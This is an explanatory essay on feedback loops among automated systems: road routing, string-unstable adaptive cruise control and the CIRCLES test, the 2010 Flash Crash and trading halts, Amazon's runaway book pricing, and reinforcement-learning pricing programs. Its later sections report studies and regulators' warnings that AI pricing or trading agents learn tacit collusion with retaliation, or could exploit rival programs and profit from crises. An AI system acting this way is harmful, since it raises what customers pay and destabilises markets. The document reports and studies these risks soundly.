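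- The planner cares about total travel time. If the aim is to shorten the longest trip, the price of anarchy can be as high as n − 1 in a network with n junctions, according to *The Price of Anarchy for Selfish Ring Routing is Two* (2012). For linear delays on a ring of roads, it is at most 2.

The number of trips is fixed as well, and the delay on a road depends only on the cars using that road.

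A planner can reduce the loss from self-chosen routes even if it can only make roads slower, for instance by retiming traffic lights. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) studies this case and counts the added delay towards total travel time. For two parallel roads with linear delays, the planner can cut the worst-case ratio of total travel time under self-chosen routes to the optimal total from 4/3 to about 1.19.

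### Road closures and navigation apps

Traffic has improved in several cities after they closed a road. In Stuttgart, investment in new roads did not improve traffic until the authorities closed a newly built section in 1969. New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and congestion nearby fell. Traffic in central Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway to restore the stream beneath it.

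None of these was a controlled experiment, and Earth Day in 1990 fell on a Sunday. Closures can also reduce the number of trips, which Braess's model holds fixed. After a fire closed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, traffic on the city's other bridges rose, but the total number of crossings fell over the next two years. Traffic may therefore speed up after a closure because drivers are using better routes or because some have stopped driving, and average speeds alone cannot show which.

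Models of real street networks avoid this problem but depend on their own assumptions. In 2008, Hyejin Youn, Michael Gastner and Hawoong Jeong simulated traffic in Boston, London and New York. They estimated that self-interested routing could lengthen travel times by up to about 30%, and they identified streets whose closure should shorten journeys.

Navigation apps probably bring drivers closer to the model, because they show each user the fastest route at that moment. In January 2018 Leonia, a borough near the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey, closed most of its streets to non-residents at rush hour because apps were sending bridge traffic through them. This is good evidence that apps move traffic onto small roads, but it doesn't show whether total travel time rose. An app with enough users could in principle act as the planner and spread them across routes. But it would have to give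 some users the 67.5-minute route while others took 45 minutes, and the users on the slower route could switch to a rival app.

### How a slowdown grows along a column

Adaptive cruise control raises a different problem, because the loss can grow with every car that joins the line. When one car slows briefly, the disturbance dies out if each following car slows a little less than the one ahead. Engineers call such a column string stable. In a string-unstable column, small disturbances can grow as they pass backwards.

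The growth is exponential in the number of cars. If each car amplifies a change of speed by a factor of 1.1, twenty cars amplify it by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, so a 3 mph slowdown at the front becomes a 20 mph slowdown at the back. With a factor of 0.9, the same slowdown would shrink to less than half a mile per hour. Someone testing a single car might barely notice the difference between the two factors.

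Human drivers also amplify disturbances, so traffic jams can form on an open road without an accident or a bottleneck. In 2008, a Japanese team led by Yuki Sugiyama asked people to drive steadily round a circular track, and a stop-and-go wave soon appeared. Automated cars could in principle do better, and many simulations predicted that adaptive cruise control would smooth traffic.

### Road tests of commercial cruise control

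In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers, ranging from a compact hatchback to a full-size SUV. They had no access to the carmakers' software, so they inferred its behaviour from more than 1,200 miles of driving. In most tests, a lead car went through a set pattern of speed changes while the test car followed under adaptive cruise control. GPS receivers tracked both cars.

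The researchers then fitted a simple equation to each car at its closest and its widest following setting:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − η − t × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

Here η is the gap the car keeps at a standstill and t is the time gap it tries to hold, so the desired gap is η + t × own speed. k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects an error in the gap, and k₂ sets how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed. The model also includes a delay in the car's sensing of the gap and relative speed. All seven cars were string unstable at both settings.

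To check the result on the road, the researchers lined up seven identical cars, set to the shortest following distance, behind a lead car travelling at 50 mph. When the lead car slowed to 44 mph, each car behind it braked harder than the one in front, until the last dropped below 25 mph and its cruise control switched off, leaving the driver to take over. The 6 mph slowdown had grown to 25 mph across seven cars, a factor of about 1.23 per car. The fitted model understated this instability, predicting that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph.

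The fitted values help explain why a controller that works well for one car fails in a column. When the lead car slows by 6 mph, or 2.7 metres per second, the following car's desired gap shrinks too. At the closest setting, its time gap is 0.82 seconds, so the gap should shrink by 0.82 × 2.7 = 2.2 metres. But the sensing delay is 0.95 seconds, so even if the car then copied the lead car's braking perfectly, the gap would shrink by 0.95 × 2.7 = 2.6 metres. The car must then drive more slowly than the lead car for a while to reopen the gap, and the next car has to respond to this larger slowdown.

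Gentle reactions make the problem worse. If one ignores the delay, the equation implies that a car never amplifies a disturbance only when

k₁t² + 2k₂t ≥ 2

For the fitted values, the left-hand side ranges from 0.30 to 0.89. The car model used in the column test would have to react to speed differences about three and a half times as strongly as it does to satisfy the condition at its closest setting. Passengers would then feel every small change in the speed of the car ahead as a jerk, and because the car responds almost a second late, it might start to oscillate by itself. A longer time gap also helps, but it leaves more room for other drivers to cut in. The carmaker's customer notices jerks and cutting in, but the instability affects drivers further back.

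These tests cover only two manufacturers and one model year, and only one model was driven in a column. In simulated columns, one SUV at its closest setting disengaged its cruise control when there were more than four vehicles, whereas the hybrid hatchback did not in columns of up to fifteen. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) had earlier found, in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, that a 2015 luxury electric car was also string unstable, although columns of moderate length could still damp some disturbances.

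The tests also did not include human drivers, and the researchers warned that cruise control might still amplify disturbances less than people do. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) makes that comparison and, as its title suggests, favours human drivers. Its human baseline is a small sample: four selected runs of one column of 25 cars, measured in Hefei, China, and ranging from smooth driving to repeated stop-and-go. The fuel figures are calculated from the power each car would need.

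### Controllers designed for the whole column

String instability results from design choices, and engineers know how to avoid it. A controller that keeps a constant time gap can be string stable if it reacts quickly enough for that gap, but one that keeps a constant distance can be string stable only if the cars communicate. With radio links, a car can respond to braking further ahead before the disturbance reaches it, so a closely spaced column can remain stable. A US government consortium demonstrated such columns on Interstate 15 in San Diego in 1997, but the programme ended soon afterwards as research budgets tightened.

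Connected cars can also respond to the traffic behind them. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) distinguishes cars that respond only to vehicles ahead, and so affect those behind without measuring the effect, from cars that measure the traffic behind and adjust to it. Its analysis covers only a single lane with no overtaking.

All this requires many cars with compatible equipment. In mixed traffic, it would be more practical if a few well-designed cars could stabilise many ordinary ones. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes a test of this idea by Raphael Stern and colleagues on a circular track 260 metres round. With 21 or 22 cars, human driving produced a stop-and-go wave within a couple of minutes. The researchers then switched on a controller in a single car, which damped the wave. When that car returned to human driving at the end of the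 experiment, the wave came back, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023).

The experiment shows that one car in about twenty can change the behaviour of the whole group. But a ring makes this easier, because the controlled car influences the same few cars again and again, and no car can change lanes or join from a ramp.

### The CIRCLES test on Interstate 24

CIRCLES, a consortium of US universities working with carmakers, tested the idea in November 2022 by putting 100 modified cars, nearly all Nissan Rogues, into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Unlike ordinary cruise control, the cars' controllers were meant to smooth the entire traffic flow and save fuel for every vehicle in it, according to Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page.

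*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a design with two layers. A central server, the Speed Planner, combined reports from the cars with commercial traffic data and sent each car a target speed. The commercial data were about three minutes old and averaged over stretches of roughly half a mile, so a controller in each car chose the final speed using the car's own sensors. On the Nissans, the controller changed the speed setting of the factory cruise control by electrically imitating button presses. CIRCLES combined central design with a limited form of central control, and the driver could override both layers.

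In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) explain how they trained the Nissans' controller with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In the simulator, a lead car repeated speeds recorded from human drivers on the same motorway. The controlled car followed it, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the controlled car. Their behaviour showed how well the controller smoothed the traffic. The researchers therefore treated the whole line of cars as part of the problem, which a carmaker tuning a single car has no reason to do.

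One version raised fuel economy by 23% in simulated stop-and-go waves but cut speeds by 28% on clear roads. The team therefore used it only below 60 mph and used another version above that. In a simulation based on recorded congestion, the combined controller improved fuel economy by 9.1% when it controlled 4% of cars. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports simulated fuel savings of more than 15% in large waves.

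The road test was much harder to interpret. On Monday the cars ran their factory cruise control as a comparison, and on Tuesday bad weather kept the main fleet off the road. The learned controller ran from Wednesday to Friday. Drivers had it engaged 38% of the time on Wednesday and 78% on Thursday, an increase Lee and colleagues attribute to drivers growing more comfortable with it and to more reliable communication. Yet Jang and colleagues report that the Speed Planner's server responded slowly or not at all on Thursday because one query needed more and more computing power. They fixed this for Friday.

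The researchers used 276 roadside cameras to track every vehicle along a four-mile stretch. They compared vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active controlled car, because traffic varied too much from day to day to compare dates. Speeds varied less close behind a controlled car, and estimated fuel use was lower. On Friday, a combined measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations in slow traffic was 29% lower for vehicles within 300 metres of a controlled car than for those 300 to 600 metres behind (10.23 against 14.40).

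One would expect that pattern if the controllers damped waves, but it could have other causes. Drivers chose when to engage the system and may have done so more readily in calmer traffic. The fuel comparison is even weaker evidence. It uses fuel burned per unit of time, and vehicles close behind the controlled cars were also travelling more slowly. A slower car can burn less fuel per second without burning less per mile. The fuel figures are also estimates from vehicle models. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) has since compared such models with real cars on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place.

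Lee and colleagues also followed individual waves. On Wednesday, one wave shrank as it passed two active cars, grew as four inactive ones drove through it, and shrank again at the next active group. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that one car in the fleet, with a hand-designed controller, dissipated a stop-and-go wave in open traffic. These are selected episodes, and nobody has shown how often the same thing happened across the week. The fleet did not remove the waves altogether, and the team had not expected it to, because controlled cars made up only about 1 to 3% of the traffic.

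The field test gives preliminary evidence of local smoothing but no reliable figure for fuel saved across the motorway. The 9.1% gain comes from the simulation. Jang and colleagues say that further analysis could change their first conclusions.

A later paper, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026), uses the same cameras to estimate how much smoothing the waves could reduce emissions. It reconstructs more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories from nine weeks of weekday mornings from May to July 2024. A larger sample of ordinary traffic can give a better estimate of how much the waves add to emissions, but road tests would still be needed to show that a controller can achieve any of the reduction.

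The road's operator can also try to smooth traffic without modifying any cars, by changing the speed limits on electronic signs. A learned system now does this on Interstate 24. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) compares it with an older rule-based system over 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. The older system ran on the same data, but drivers never saw the limits it chose. The evaluation can therefore compare the two systems' decisions, but it cannot show how traffic would have responded to the older system's limits.

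## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs can affect each other in a loop, unlike cars in a line, where a slowdown passes from each car to the one behind. One program's orders change the prices and trading volumes that other programs react to, and their reactions can change what the first program does. On 6 May 2010, such a loop helped push the main US share indices down by 5 to 6% within minutes. The indices then recovered almost as quickly.

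Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash, and their staffs published a joint report that September. The times and quantities below come from its executive summary, as reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

### From one large sale to a five-second pause

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt that day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%, and standing orders to buy the E-mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

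At 2:32 a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The staff report does not name the company, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The whole sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the first 75,000 contracts of an earlier sale had taken more than five hours, when the company combined manual trading with programs that also accounted for price and time.

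The likely first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and rarely hold much for long. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those four minutes the price fell by about 3%. With few other buyers, the high-frequency traders began reselling contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price dropped another 1.7%, and standing buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

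At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The safeguard is triggered when a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, would move the price more than six index points. Trading then resumed with an auction like the one that starts each trading day. The price steadied, soon began to rise, and by 3:08 had almost returned to its level before the drop. The fund's program kept selling as the price rose, until about 2:51.

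### How volume sped up the selling

The fund's 9% rule treated volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. This works tolerably well when each trade passes a contract to someone who wants to keep it. When traders resell a contract seconds after buying it, each resale adds to the volume although nobody has agreed to hold the contract for long. The resulting loop had three steps:

1. The program sold contracts to traders who soon resold them.
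2. The resales raised the volume.
3. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

A simple model, which is not in the staff report, shows how strong the loop could become. Let Vₜ be the volume in minute t and B the part of it that has nothing to do with the program. Let k be the number of trades that follow from each contract the program sells, counting its own sale and every later resale. Then

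Vₜ = B + 0.09 k Vₜ₋₁

If buyers keep what they buy, k is 1 and volume settles about 10% above B. If k is 5, volume settles 82% above B, and if k is 10, at ten times B. If k exceeds about 11 (1/0.09), volume never settles, and the program sells more every minute until its order runs out. Nobody measured k on the day, and contracts from other sellers also changed hands repeatedly. But in those 14 seconds the high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they added to their holdings.

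The same figures show that volume had diverged widely from willingness to buy. High-frequency traders accounted for about 49% of trading, so total volume in the 14 seconds was about 55,000 contracts. Nine per cent of that is roughly 5,000, but standing orders to buy at 2:45:28 covered fewer than 1,050.

### The spread to individual shares

The fall reached the stock market through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling its equivalent where it is more expensive. As the E-mini fell, arbitrage traders bought it and sold shares, or funds that hold all the shares in the index. This normally keeps prices in the two markets close together, but on 6 May it also passed the selling pressure from the E-mini to shares.

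Many market makers, the firms that routinely offer both to buy and sell, had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far. The systems stopped at about 2:45, and staff had to decide whether to resume. They wondered whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would later cancel their trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about. Some firms returned with worse prices or smaller orders, and a significant number left the market altogether. Others traded by hand in a few shares because they could not keep up with almost ten times the normal volume.

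Some shares then had almost no buyers, even though the E-mini was already recovering. Some sell orders matched "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at one cent, which market makers posted only because a rule required them to always quote a price. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges cancelled these trades that evening. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

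No program had to malfunction for the crash to happen. The fund's program kept to the target its user had set, although that target was a poor choice for an unsettled market. High-frequency traders limited their holdings, arbitrage traders closed a price gap, and market makers' systems stopped trading when conditions became abnormal. In the AWS outage, by contrast, engineers could identify a defect in the Enactors and promise to fix it.

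The market makers' pauses are the clearest case of a precaution that protects one firm but fails when many firms take it at once. When a single market maker stops trading, its buy orders disappear, but other buyers can usually take the sell orders that keep arriving. If many stop together because they have all seen the same price fall, the market has a correlated failure and loses its buyers just when it needs them. The CME's pause stopped both buying and selling and let orders build up for an auction. The CME could impose this because it ran the only market for the E-mini, whereas US shares traded on many exchanges with different rules. According to the staff report, the pause helped restore order. The timing supports that view, though one episode cannot show whether prices would have recovered anyway.

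### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, objected to the attention the staff report gave to the fund's sale, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In the three and a half minutes before the low, the fund made less than 5% of all sales, and it sold more than half its contracts while the market was rising. The second point is consistent with the staff report, which says the fund had sold about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts by 2:45. The low share of sales also fits the program's rule, since 9% of the previous minute's volume is less than 9% of the current minute's when volume is rising.

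However, share of volume is a poor measure of the sale's effect if much of the volume consists of the same contracts being traded repeatedly. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions for the day sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those increasing them bought about 50,000. The fund sold 35,000, more than the difference of about 30,000 between the two. This does not prove that prices would have held without the fund, since some buyers probably came in only because prices had fallen.

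CME Group also defended the 9% target as a way to adapt to the market's liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. According to the staff report, however, high volume is an unreliable sign of liquidity when prices are volatile. The number of standing orders is also an imperfect measure. In a later article, CME Group argued that a thin order book can still absorb large orders if market makers replace their quotes quickly. They did not do so on 6 May, but a program could not have detected this by checking the order book just before trading.

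CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart*, his statement on the report, that there was no single culprit. He said the market was already short of buyers when the fund's order arrived.

The role of the high-frequency traders is also disputed. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied all regular E-mini trades during the main trading hours from 3 to 6 May. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that traded throughout the day but kept their holdings small. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the other, slower ones as market makers, and measured how each group's holdings moved with prices from second to second. As prices fell on 6 May, this relationship changed for the market makers but was not significantly different from other times for the high-frequency traders.

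The high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's order. Even on ordinary days, the high-frequency traders differed from traditional market makers in that they tended to take the last orders available at a price just before it moved. On the three days before the crash, they made 34% of all purchases that matched an existing sell offer, but 58% of the last hundred such purchases before the lowest sell offer rose.

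High-frequency traders could still have made the crash worse, even though the study found no change in their trading pattern. They sold about 2,000 contracts while prices were falling, and the same amount of selling pushes prices down further when there are fewer buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues make no causal claim from their comparison of holdings and prices. Their data also leave out orders that never led to a trade, so the study cannot show who withdrew offers to buy.

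Five years after the crash, US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing to it by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. According to the complaint, for more than two hours on 6 May his program kept E-mini sell orders worth roughly $170 million to $200 million in the order book, moving them repeatedly so that nobody would accept them. He switched it off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. When prosecutors brought the charges, CME Group (2015) repeated its view that the futures market had not caused the crash.

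Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, according to his lawyers at Dechert (2020). Prosecutors had charged him with 22 counts, but he received a year of home detention after four months in a London jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash. That caution is right, because the plea establishes that he placed deceptive orders but not how far they moved prices on 6 May. If those orders contributed to the crash, part of it came from deliberate manipulation, which would still have worked through other traders' reactions.

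### Price bands and market-wide halts

The market-wide trading halts were not triggered on 6 May because the indices had not fallen far enough. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute trading pause in any large company's shares if their price changed by 10% within five minutes. The pause could start only after the extreme trades had taken place, so from 2013 the exchanges replaced it with price bands that block such trades. They also banned stub quotes and lowered the falls needed to trigger the market-wide halts.

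| Control | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Price band | Throughout the trading day, normally 5% either side of a large company's average share price over five minutes | Exchanges block trades outside the band. If the price stays stuck at its edge for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day |
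| Market-wide closure | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Share trading ends for the day |

Some index futures also have daytime price limits of 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020, they could move only 5% in either direction overnight (Sidley, *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update*, 2020).

If a share with an average price of $100 lost all its buyers, the band would block any sale below $95, preventing one-cent trades like those of 2010. But the band applies equally to flash crashes and justified falls in price. For a study of British shares, the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, defined a "mini flash crash" as a large price move, with heavy trading, that reverses within a short time. An exchange cannot use that test to decide whether to block a trade, because it has to act before it knows whether the price will recover.

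On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese markets, the new bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 US shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Arbitrage normally keeps the price of such a fund close to the value of its basket. That morning, late openings and pauses left traders without current prices for many shares, and trading in the funds themselves kept pausing. One large S&P 500 fund fell by 26% at its lowest point while the index was down about 5%. Economists at the SEC noted in a memo about that morning that trading firms also temporarily stopped quoting many options on the most volatile funds. Although each pause worked as designed, nobody had planned their combined effect.

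China had a worse experience in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closure for the day after a 7% fall. The two thresholds were so close together that traders who expected a closure had a reason to sell before trading stopped. The market closed early on 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January after less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the rule. The episode fits the magnet effect, in which an approaching halt speeds up the fall, although bad economic news was also driving prices down.

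The US market-wide halt operated four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each time trading resumed after 15 minutes, and the index's fall never reached the 13% threshold. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, published by SIFMA, a trade association of securities firms, links to a SIFMA article on the resilience of markets that spring. Trading reopened in an orderly way after the halts, which may have helped prevent a breakdown like the one in 2010, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Once futures fell to their overnight limit, their prices no longer showed how much lower buyers thought prices should be.

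The systems that enforce the controls can also fail. In June 2024 a fault in the central system that publishes the price bands halted trading in about 40 shares. Some class A shares in Berkshire Hathaway, worth more than $600,000 each, traded at $185.10 before the exchange stopped trading in them and cancelled the deals.

A shortage of standing orders does not always lead to a flash crash. According to Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil*, standing orders near the E-mini's market price collapsed over two weeks in April 2025. Share prices swung sharply, but no US market-wide halt followed.

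### AI trading agents

The selling program of 2010 followed a fixed rule that its user could have read. Central banks and securities regulators are now considering programs that learn their own strategies, but have so far issued many more warnings than observations. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, 75% of firms already used some form of AI, but only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

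In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that if many firms relied on similar models or data, they might hold similar investments and sell them together under stress. AI trading programs might also learn to exploit weaknesses in other firms' programs in ways that amplify price moves, or learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The committee also mentioned tacit collusion, a risk with a longer record in online pricing. It presented these as possibilities and did not claim that AI agents had already caused such a crash.

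IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, warned in March 2025 that many firms depend on a few AI suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked good data. In December, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board suggested that regulators might need to adjust their rules, including those on trading halts.

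Experimental evidence on herding is less alarming than the warnings, although it is narrow. In 2025 Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, gave language models a trading task from earlier laboratory studies of people. Each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what others have traded, and decides whether to buy or sell. The models copied the crowd less than people had and relied more on their own clues. Instructions to maximise profit could still lead them to herd.

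This experiment tests imitation, so it does not rule out the danger of similar models. Programs that process the same news in the same way may all sell at once without copying one another. The participants also did not face the feedback of 2010, when selling changed the trading volume that governed further selling.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests for an AI-driven market shock. To reproduce a loop like the one in the E-mini, these tests would have to let different firms' programs trade against one another. Tested alone, the fund's program would have passed a check that it kept to 9% of volume.

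## Markets of pricing programs and buying agents

In the Flash Crash, one program sold faster as trading volume rose, and its own selling raised that volume. Two booksellers' pricing programs formed a simpler feedback loop on Amazon in 2011, and an outsider worked out both rules just by watching the prices.

### A book for $23 million

The outsider was Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley. A colleague of his wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen, in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he checked the page day after day until he saw the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round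 therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a price doubles about every three days, and a book that starts at $135 reaches $23.7 million after about 51 rounds. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, and The Register (2011) reported it the following week.

Both rules probably made sense to the people who chose them, though neither program had an upper limit on its price. Eisen supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. He suspected that bordeebook, which had far more customer ratings, had no copy. In that case, bordeebook would have to buy the book elsewhere to fill an order, so it would need to charge well above profnath's price.

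Under such a pair of rules, price movements depend on the product of the two factors, so neither seller could have predicted the outcome from its own factor alone. Prices grow without limit if their product is above 1 and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. If bordeebook had also charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, both prices would have fallen by about a third of one per cent per round.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's soon followed it down to $134.97. An absurd price is easy to notice and does little harm, because nobody pays it. Competition authorities worry more about programs that keep prices moderately too high, since customers may pay those prices for years.

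### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high by reacting to one another's prices, without communicating. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built a simulated market to test whether pricing programs would learn to do this by themselves. Each program tried only to maximise its own profit.

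In the main experiment, two sellers offer similar but not identical products and set their prices at the same moment, period after period. Each seller is a Q-learning program, a simple kind of reinforcement learner. Before choosing, it observes only the two prices from the previous period. It starts with no knowledge of demand or of how its rival makes decisions. There are 15 possible prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of past prices, with 15 possible responses to each. The program keeps a table with a cell for each of these 3,375 combinations. Q(s, a) is its estimate of all the profit it will earn, now and later, if it charges price a after seeing the pair of prices s. After each period it updates the one cell it has just used:

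new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, δ is the weight on the next period's profit relative to this one's, s′ is the new pair of prices, and the maximum runs over every price a′ the program could charge next.

The program normally charges the price with the highest Q, but it must sometimes try others to learn what they earn. After t periods, it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt). With the main value of β, 4 in a million, about 67% of choices are still random after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

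To judge the result, the researchers calculated two reference points. The competitive profit πN is what each firm earns in the equilibrium of a single period. The monopoly profit πM is what each would earn if they set prices to maximise their joint profit. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.9. If π is the average profit per firm once the programs have settled, then

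profit gain = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

A gain of 0 means full competition and a gain of 1 means perfect collusion. The programs averaged 0.85 over 1,000 runs. The average gain stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed.

High prices alone do not show why neither program undercuts the other, so the researchers waited until the programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and watched the response. The other program cut its own price in the next period, typically to about 1.54 if both had been charging 1.78. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases they returned to the old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and it reduced the total discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4% on average.

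An example with invented numbers shows why such a response keeps prices up. Suppose each seller earns 10 per period at the high price and δ is 0.95, so keeping the high price is worth 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200. A price cut earns 14 in the first period. If the rival retaliates and the seller's profits are 6, 7, 8 and 9 over the next four periods before returning to 10, the cut is worth only about 195. If the rival did nothing, it would be worth 204. A program that has tried price cuts against a rival that retaliates will therefore record a lower Q for cutting than for keeping the high price, even though nobody programmed it with the concept of a price war.

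### Collusion or failure to learn

Programs can also charge high prices because they have learned badly. Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found that Q-learning sellers kept prices up even without memory of past prices. Such sellers cannot punish a price cut because they have no record of it, so their high prices looked more like a mistake than collusion. The difference matters because a firm could replace a program that misses easy profits with a better one, and competition would return.

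Calvano and colleagues tested for this by removing the programs' memory and, separately, by reducing the weight they gave to future profit. Retaliation cannot work in either case, and prices fell close to the competitive level. They also calculated the best possible reply to each program's final strategy. In about half the runs both programs were already playing it, and on average a program earned only 0.2% less than the best reply would have, so even a much cleverer rival could have gained little by undercutting them.

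In 2021 John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed that the prices such programs reach depend heavily on how they learn. Their programs were designed to maximise only current profit, so true collusion was impossible. Those that learned only from the price they had charged could still end up near the monopoly price, while those that also worked out what other prices would have earned became competitive. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that their own programs had tried prices at random, whereas the other team's had switched prices mechanically, and that with random exploration the programs do learn genuine collusion. Both results can be right, and together they imply that a regulator can't infer collusion from high prices alone, and that a firm's choice of learning method affects what its customers pay.

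The market's features matter too, though less than one might expect:

| Change to the two-seller market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Large random swings in demand | 0.70 |
| One seller's costs are a quarter of the other's | 0.71 |
| A seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
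| Future profit counts for little (δ = 0.35) | 0.16 |

Part of the drop with three or four sellers may come from poorer learning. With four sellers, the table has more than 750,000 cells, but the researchers did not increase exploration to match. When they increased exploration for three sellers, the gain rose to about 0.75. They changed most of these features one at a time, but real markets combine them.

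A more serious objection is that the programs learn slowly. With mid-range settings, they took about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if a period lasts five minutes. Profits began to rise well before the programs settled, and firms can train programs in a simulator before using them. But collusion learned with one partner does not transfer directly to another. When the researchers paired each trained program with a new rival, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Faster learning methods might shorten this further, but the experiment did not include any.

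### Evidence from German petrol stations

Petrol stations in Germany must report their prices to a public database, and software that sets those prices automatically became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the first study of how such software affects competition across a real market.

Nobody publishes which stations use the software, so the researchers had to infer it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers with the same title as the paper, explains the method. For each station, the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often it changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. They counted a station as a user if the sharpest changes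 in at least two of these four measures fell within the same four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, and most of the changes fell in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign of support from headquarters, which may encourage adoption for reasons that have little to do with conditions at any one station. They estimated that the software raised a station's margin, the difference between its price and its costs, by about 15%, which would be 1.2 cents a litre for a station with a margin of 8 cents.

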